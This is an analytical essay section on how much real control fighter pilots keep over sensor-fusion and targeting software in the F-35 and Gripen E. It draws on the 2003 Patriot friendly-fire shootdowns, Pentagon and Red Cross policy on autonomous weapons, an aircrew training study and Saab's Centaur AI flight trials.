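The Pentagon already has much of the equipment in its Joint Simulation Environment, where the true identity of every simulated aircraft is known. Finding 64 available fighter pilots would probably be harder.

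## What the pilot still decides, and whether that is control

A pilot's trust in the software matters most where the pilot still has a decision to make. The pilot or the software must make at least seven decisions between first detecting an aircraft and launching a missile. For each one, the software can act alone, propose an option or wait for the pilot. Saab and Lockheed Martin have described the beginning and end of this sequence fairly clearly, but have said much less about the middle.

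### Seven decisions before a launch

The entry on target ranking has the weakest support in the table below. Army Recognition's *Saab integrates human-machine collaboration and AI into Gripen fighter jet* claims that the Gripen prioritises threats automatically, but the article is promotional and names no source. The F-35's software also ranks tracks, but Lemons and colleagues describe this only as a way to decide which tracks need better data, and do not say who ranks targets for attack.

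| Decision | F-35 | Gripen E | On whose word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor mode | Software acts alone, but the pilot can select a single sensor | The pilot sets a task and software chooses the settings | F-35: Lemons and colleagues, SLDinfo. Gripen E: Halmetoja, in Deep Product Interviews |
| Which radar transmits | Software controls its own aircraft's radar. Unknown: whether it can switch on another's | Software chooses among the formation's radars. Unknown: whether a pilot can refuse | F-35: Lemons and colleagues. Gripen E: The Strategist |
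| Merging tracks | Software acts alone | Software acts alone, but the pilot can exclude a sensor | F-35: Lemons and colleagues. Gripen E: Halmetoja, in Deep Product Interviews |
| Declaring identity | Software applies a rule that the pilot can program. Unknown: whether the pilot must confirm the result | Unknown | F-35: Lemons and colleagues |
| Ranking targets for attack | Unknown | Software acts alone, on weak evidence | Gripen E: Army Recognition |
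| Assigning shooters | Unknown | One Gripen can assign targets to the others. Unknown: whether its pilot or its software decides | Gripen E: Halmetoja, in Deep Product Interviews |
| Releasing a weapon | Software waits for the pilot | Software suggests a weapon and waits for the pilot | F-35: inferred. Gripen E: Saab |

The last entry for the F-35 is an inference from Lemons and colleagues' description of the software as an aid to the pilot's decisions. Neither company has publicly described a mode in which the aircraft launches a missile without the pilot. Saab says the Gripen "performs certain missions without the pilot's assistance", but does not say which missions. Defensive measures such as flares may work differently from missiles. The F-35 can release them in response to a threat or pre-emptively, following a plan for that type of threat, and Lemons and colleagues do not say whether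 the pilot has to approve each release.

### A rule for declaring an aircraft hostile

A pilot who approves a shot relies on an identity that the software may have declared. Rules of engagement are a commander's instructions on when forces may attack. To declare an identity, the F-35's software applies a rule that the pilot has programmed into what Lemons and colleagues call the rules-of-engagement assistant. They describe this function only briefly and do not explain whether the pilot can change the rule in flight or whether a headquarters limits what the pilot can enter.

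In *Employment Considerations for 5th Generation Systems* (2021), Cochran, a US Navy test pilot who worked at a NATO-accredited air power centre, describes the procedure that such a rule probably supports. The law of armed conflict requires a reasonable belief that the target is military, and governments often demand more, which they call positive identification. Commanders give their forces a matrix showing which combinations of information are sufficient. The pilot can compare the sensor data with the matrix, which is manual identification, or the software can analyse the data and give the pilot the answer, which is autonomous identification. Cochran says that an electronic identification can be certain enough to be sufficient by itself.

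Earlier automatic choices can affect the shot. Suppose the pilot's rule is to declare an aircraft hostile if the software is at least 90 percent confident that it is an enemy fighter and it has not answered an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a radio signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically. An enemy fighter is 80 kilometres ahead with its radar on. An airliner with a broken transponder is 70 kilometres ahead, on the same bearing but higher up. The sensor manager has kept the F-35's radar silent to avoid exposing the formation.

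Cloud hides the fighter from the infrared sensor, so only the airliner has a track. The F-35's electronic-warfare antennas pick up the fighter's radar, but they measure only its bearing, which matches the airliner's. The software therefore assigns the signal to the airliner's track and calculates a 93 percent probability that the object is an enemy fighter. The airliner does not answer the IFF query, so both conditions are met. A red diamond appears, and the pilot fires at the airliner.

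The pilot made two real decisions, setting the rule and taking the shot, and neither prevented the mistake. A single radar look would probably have shown two aircraft at different distances, but the software had ruled that out. A threshold of 95 percent would have prevented this declaration, along with many correct ones. Adding a different kind of condition, such as a recent radar measurement, would be more useful. The assistant may allow this, since Lemons and colleagues write that its rule covers "sensing states" as well as confidences.

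If the mission's file of known radars describes one wrongly, four F-35s with that file will all make the same mistake, so their agreement doesn't confirm the identification. Lemons and colleagues add that the file helps to schedule what the receivers scan for. The people who prepare it therefore influence which signals the aircraft are likely to detect, as well as how the software identifies them.

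Software that makes different mistakes from the ordinary software could provide a second opinion. The AI model in the F-35 demonstration gave the pilot what Lockheed Martin (2026) calls an "independent" combat identification. But if the model and the ordinary software both work from a signal that has been matched to the wrong aircraft, both may identify the airliner as a fighter. The company also says that engineers trained the model to recognise a new type of emitter within minutes and reloaded it for the next flight. This would help against an unfamiliar radar, but it leaves little time to check that the model still recognises the old ones.

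### Who answers for the wingman's exposure

The choice of radar affects the evidence and can also put a pilot in danger. In the earlier example with four fighters, the software chose aircraft 2's radar because someone had given that aircraft a low exposure cost. Saab has not said who sets such costs in the Gripen E, if the aircraft uses them. Halmetoja told Deep Product Interviews that an air force can itself change the aircraft's tactical software, and that a squadron can make some minor changes within hours. If these changes can include exposure costs, a squadron officer could decide how the software distributes danger among the pilots. Otherwise the pilots fly with a compromise that Saab's engineers chose, presumably with the customer's approval.

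The pilot of aircraft 2 could probably refuse in advance, since Halmetoja says pilots can adjust the emission settings in the air. Refusing at the last moment is much harder, because a short transmission may be over before the pilot has read a warning. A refusal also moves the danger to someone else, in the example aircraft 1. If all four pilots could refuse freely, the danger would fall on whoever refused last. It would make more sense to let the formation leader settle such choices, and to let individual pilots refuse when they know something the software doesn't, such as that a missile is already on its way.

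Formation leaders have long been able to expose one pilot for the benefit of the group, for example by radioing a wingman to switch on the radar. The wingman knew who had given the order and could object, and the leader might have to defend it after landing. When software makes the choice, several people have contributed to it, and none of them may have considered that particular wingman.

Cochran writes that everyone in the chain of command, from the operations staff to the pilot, is responsible for an attack, and that each must act on the facts they had or should reasonably have obtained. He is discussing harm to the target, but the same standard would work for harm to a wingman. The commander who approves the settings would be responsible for the compromise they contain, and the manufacturer for whether the software follows them. The formation leader would be responsible for using them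 on this mission, but the wingman could hardly be responsible for a transmission that nobody had announced.

To apply this standard after a loss, an air force would need records of which settings the aircraft carried, who had approved them, and which other radars the software had considered. Neither manufacturer has described such a log. DOT&E has complained that the F-35 does not automatically record even its software resets, which gives some reason to doubt that the aircraft keeps one.

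During NATO's 2011 operation over Libya, Cochran writes, national "red-card holders" could veto the use of their country's aircraft on a mission. In a multinational formation, no official could review a radar choice made in a fraction of a second, so countries whose fighters share sensors in this way would have to agree before take-off on how to weigh each aircraft's exposure. Otherwise, one country's pilots might take most of the risk without their government knowing.

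### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The best-documented failures of people supervising automated identification come from the Patriot, a ground-based US Army missile system that defends against aircraft and ballistic missiles. According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), the system fires in semi-automatic mode only after an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked with the Patriot since the late 1970s, argued before its first deployment that the automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft.

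On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq, killing both crew members. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's summary of the Royal Air Force inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the battery's computer classified the descending aircraft as an incoming anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The battery's crew sent an IFF query and got no answer. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

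The Patriot computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were broad because they had to cover missiles worldwide, although only Iraq's were a threat. The Tornado met those criteria when it began its descent. Its IFF had a fault, probably in the power supply, with no indication in the cockpit. The Patriot crew could not query an unencrypted IFF mode either, because nobody had loaded the codes. They also had limited information about other air traffic because some of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The inquiry found that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft when its flight path changed.

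According to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command blamed the misidentification on the failed IFF and found no negligence by the Patriot crew. But the British inquiry listed eight contributing factors, including the classification criteria, the rules of engagement and the crew's training to trust the system. The British list is more useful to designers because it shows how many people had influenced the crew's decision before the Tornado appeared.

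Hawley writes that after this incident, commanders wanted a second look before each shot, so they kept the systems in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. Interference between radars then produced a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to be ready, intending only to prepare, but because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. There was no ballistic missile, and the interceptor's seeker picked up a US Navy F-18 instead. The pilot died. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer, which Hawley thought unjustified because the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do.

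The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, still judged the Patriot a substantial success against missiles. The batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none caused damage. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period, and Patriots shot down two aircraft, a low error rate of about one in 20,000 sorties. But those shootdowns were two of only 11 engagements, so nearly one in five engagements was against a friendly aircraft. When friends greatly outnumber enemies, even a very reliable classifier can produce a worrying share of wrong shots.

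The Army and its outside advisers both wanted operators to do more. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing that recommended manual operation and avoiding isolated batteries. The Defense Science Board called for more operator control, supported by changes in software, displays and training. Hawley doubted that people can monitor such a system reliably, and McDaniel had the same doubt about cockpits.

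The Tornado case is the closest comparison with fighters. According to the British account, people made the final decision, but nearly all their evidence came through the system whose classification they were approving. The F-18 case is less relevant because it depended on a mode in which the system fires unless someone intervenes, and neither Saab nor Lockheed Martin describes such a mode for air-to-air missiles.

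Fighters also have advantages that the batteries lacked. The Defense Science Board wrote that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone", while fighters in a formation receive measurements from several places. If one aircraft misidentifies an object, another may correct it, although an error in a shared file or a badly merged track can mislead all four. A fighter pilot can also turn away or approach from another direction to get a better view, whereas a battery crew that believes a missile is coming at it cannot move the battery. But more sensors do not guarantee a correct identification. In the third friendly-fire incident the board describes, a US aircraft fired on a Patriot battery mistaken for an enemy missile site.

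### What law and policy cover

The main US policy is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The January 2023 version, which the Pentagon may have revised since, requires weapon systems to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. Under it, a weapon system is semi-autonomous if an operator selects the targets, even when software finds, tracks, identifies and prioritises them. A fighter whose pilot selects every target is therefore semi-autonomous.

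The directive therefore applies to sensor management only indirectly. It requires weapon systems to be tested realistically and to have controls that trained operators can understand, but it does not require a person to choose which radar transmits or to have independent evidence for a track. Hawley's experience also suggests that a general requirement may change little. Air-defence systems had operated for about 20 years under a rule demanding "positive human control", which nobody had clearly defined. He writes that in practice it could mean little more than "a warm body" at the controls.

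The International Committee of the Red Cross took a stricter position in 2021, calling for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. For other autonomous weapons, it wanted limits on targets, duration and area, and enough human supervision for someone to intervene in time. But it defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks targets without human intervention, so a fighter whose pilot approves each shot falls outside these proposals too. The Red Cross and the Pentagon disagree about weapons that fire by themselves, but their positions include little about software that prepares the evidence for a human decision. The European Union's AI Act does not cover such software when it is used exclusively for military purposes.

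### Whether approving the shot is enough

Some people think that control over tasks and weapons is enough. They argue that the software is only a better instrument as long as the pilot decides what to look for, what proof to require and whether to fire. They can point out that no pilot has ever fought beyond visual range with unprocessed evidence. Older radars also filtered their echoes before displaying them, and in the 1960s Draken pilots followed a ground computer's directions to targets they had not detected themselves. Commanders, too, routinely rely on reports without inspecting every sensor.

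The law largely supports this view. Cochran describes the standard as a reasonable belief based on the available information, and a well-tested identification could satisfy it. Software may also identify aircraft more accurately than a busy pilot who has to compare the data by hand, so requiring human involvement at every step could make the decision worse.

The opposing argument is that approval adds little if the pilot cannot find a reason to refuse. In the airliner case, the pilot could have studied the red diamond for another minute and still have fired. The people who wrote the matching software and chose the passive sensors had more influence on the result than the pilot. On this view, control requires some influence over the evidence, or at least access to evidence that the fusion software has not interpreted.

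A pilot can check a target's identity without pointing the radar by hand. According to Lemons and colleagues, the F-35's infrared targeting camera can passively show an image of another aircraft. A pilot close enough to see an airliner's shape would have a reason to reject the red diamond marking it as hostile. SLDinfo reported in 2012 that engineers had also given pilots a way to select a single sensor, because test pilots might otherwise have had trouble isolating one from the fused system. The same control could help pilots isolate a sensor in combat.

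The strongest objection to independent checks is that they take time. The British inquiry thought that waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, but waiting for a real anti-radiation missile could have killed the Patriot crew. Cloud and distance can also make the camera useless. A sensible rule would depend on the situation. When airliners or friendly aircraft are nearby and the target poses no immediate threat, the pilot should have at least one piece of evidence from outside the fused track. When the target has just launched a missile, the fused identity may have to be enough. If the F-35's assistant allows it, the pilot could store a separate rule for each situation.

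### When some of the aircraft have no pilot

Uncrewed aircraft make it easier to decide whose radar should transmit. Suppose a drone joins the four fighters in the earlier example, with a radar as accurate as aircraft 2's and an exposure cost of 0.05. The software would choose the drone, and no pilot would take the risk. The drone's exposure cost should still be above zero, because the formation loses a sensor if the enemy shoots it down. The US directive excludes unarmed platforms, so a drone that carries only sensors may not be covered, even when its data lead to a shot.

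Approving targets becomes harder because drones can propose them faster than a pilot can examine them. In *Cognitive Reinforcement for Aircrew Coordination With Autonomous Collaborative Platforms in Next-Generation Fighters*, Hurault, Jarry and colleagues (2026) tested this at the French air force's academy. Forty military aircrew, with an average age of about 24, flew a low-altitude route in virtual reality for 15 minutes. Every 90 seconds, a display showed a target, a reference point and a statement about their relative positions. Participants had ten seconds to judge whether the statement was correct, and half were wrong.

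At first they made mistakes in about half the cases, which is what guessing would produce. Eighteen of them then practised for 45 minutes on 160 similar problems, with feedback after each. The next day their error rate was 25 percent, compared with 43 percent for the 22 who had not practised. The practised group took 6.0 seconds to answer on average, compared with 7.1 for the others. Both groups found the second flight less demanding than the first, by about the same amount, so perceived workload did not indicate which crews had improved.

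The next table applies these error rates to an invented case in which drones make 1,000 proposals and 95 percent of them are right. It assumes that people make mistakes equally often with right and wrong proposals.

| Who reviews the proposals | Wrong ones approved | Right ones rejected | Share of approvals that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50 | 0 | 5.0% |
| Aircrew with a 48% error rate | 24 | 456 | 4.6% |
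| Aircrew with a 25% error rate | About 13 | About 238 | 1.7% |

The untrained reviewers reject nearly half of the good proposals, and the proposals they keep are hardly better on average. Training makes the review useful, though trained reviewers still reject a quarter of the good proposals. The task tested spatial judgment under pressure, not identification, so the numbers may not carry over to real targets. But the results show why an approval step needs testing like any other part of the system. Hurault and colleagues note that French doctrine leaves decisions on lethal force to people, which makes it more important that those people can judge a proposal well.

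Pilots could also approve whole plans instead of single targets. *Mission Management in Human Autonomy Teams* (Ernst, Thomas-Friedrich and Friedrich, 2026) presents a German Aerospace Center cockpit display for doing this. In the paper's example, eight drones are about to attack an airfield when a missile system appears near the runway. The planning software offers two new plans, each with an expected success rate, a risk level and coloured symbols for problems. The pilot compares the plans side by side and can open the details behind each symbol.

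This is a fairly strong form of task-level control. One plan may be more likely to succeed while the other is likely to lose fewer drones, and the pilot decides which matters more. But the pilot compares the plans using estimates from the same software that produced them. If the software underestimates the missile system's range, both plans will look safer than they are. The details help only if they include information that could reveal this mistake. Fighter pilots helped develop the display, but Ernst and colleagues had not yet evaluated it with them.

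An AI agent can also take over the flying. Army Recognition's *Saab tests AI-controlled Gripen E fighter jet against human pilot* (2025) reports that the agent Centaur made three flights in a Gripen E between 28 May and 3 June 2025. SOFX's *AI-Powered Combat Capabilities Tested on Saab Gripen Jets* quotes Saab's statement that Centaur carried out complex manoeuvres by itself and "cued the pilot to fire". A human pilot was on board for safety. On the third flight, against a Gripen D, the testers varied the starting distance, speed and angle, and in some runs removed the command-and-control data, according to DefenseMirror's *Saab Tests AI Co-Pilot in Gripen Fighter Jet for First Time*.

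Saab and Helsing say that Centaur assists the pilot rather than replacing them. The pilot still decided whether to fire, but the agent had chosen the approach, the position and when to give the cue. A pilot who has not flown the approach may have less sense of what the opponent is doing, and so fewer grounds to reject the cue. Faster engagements would add to this difficulty. In European Security & Defence's *Saab flies Gripen E with AI* (2025), Saab's chief innovation officer, Marcus Wandt, says that AI enables "even more fast-moving decision making".

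Future trials could test the agent's cues in the way proposed earlier for tracks. Testers could make some cues wrong and compare how often pilots reject wrong and right cues, with and without an independent source of evidence in the cockpit. If pilots rejected both equally often, their approval would not be an effective check on the agent.
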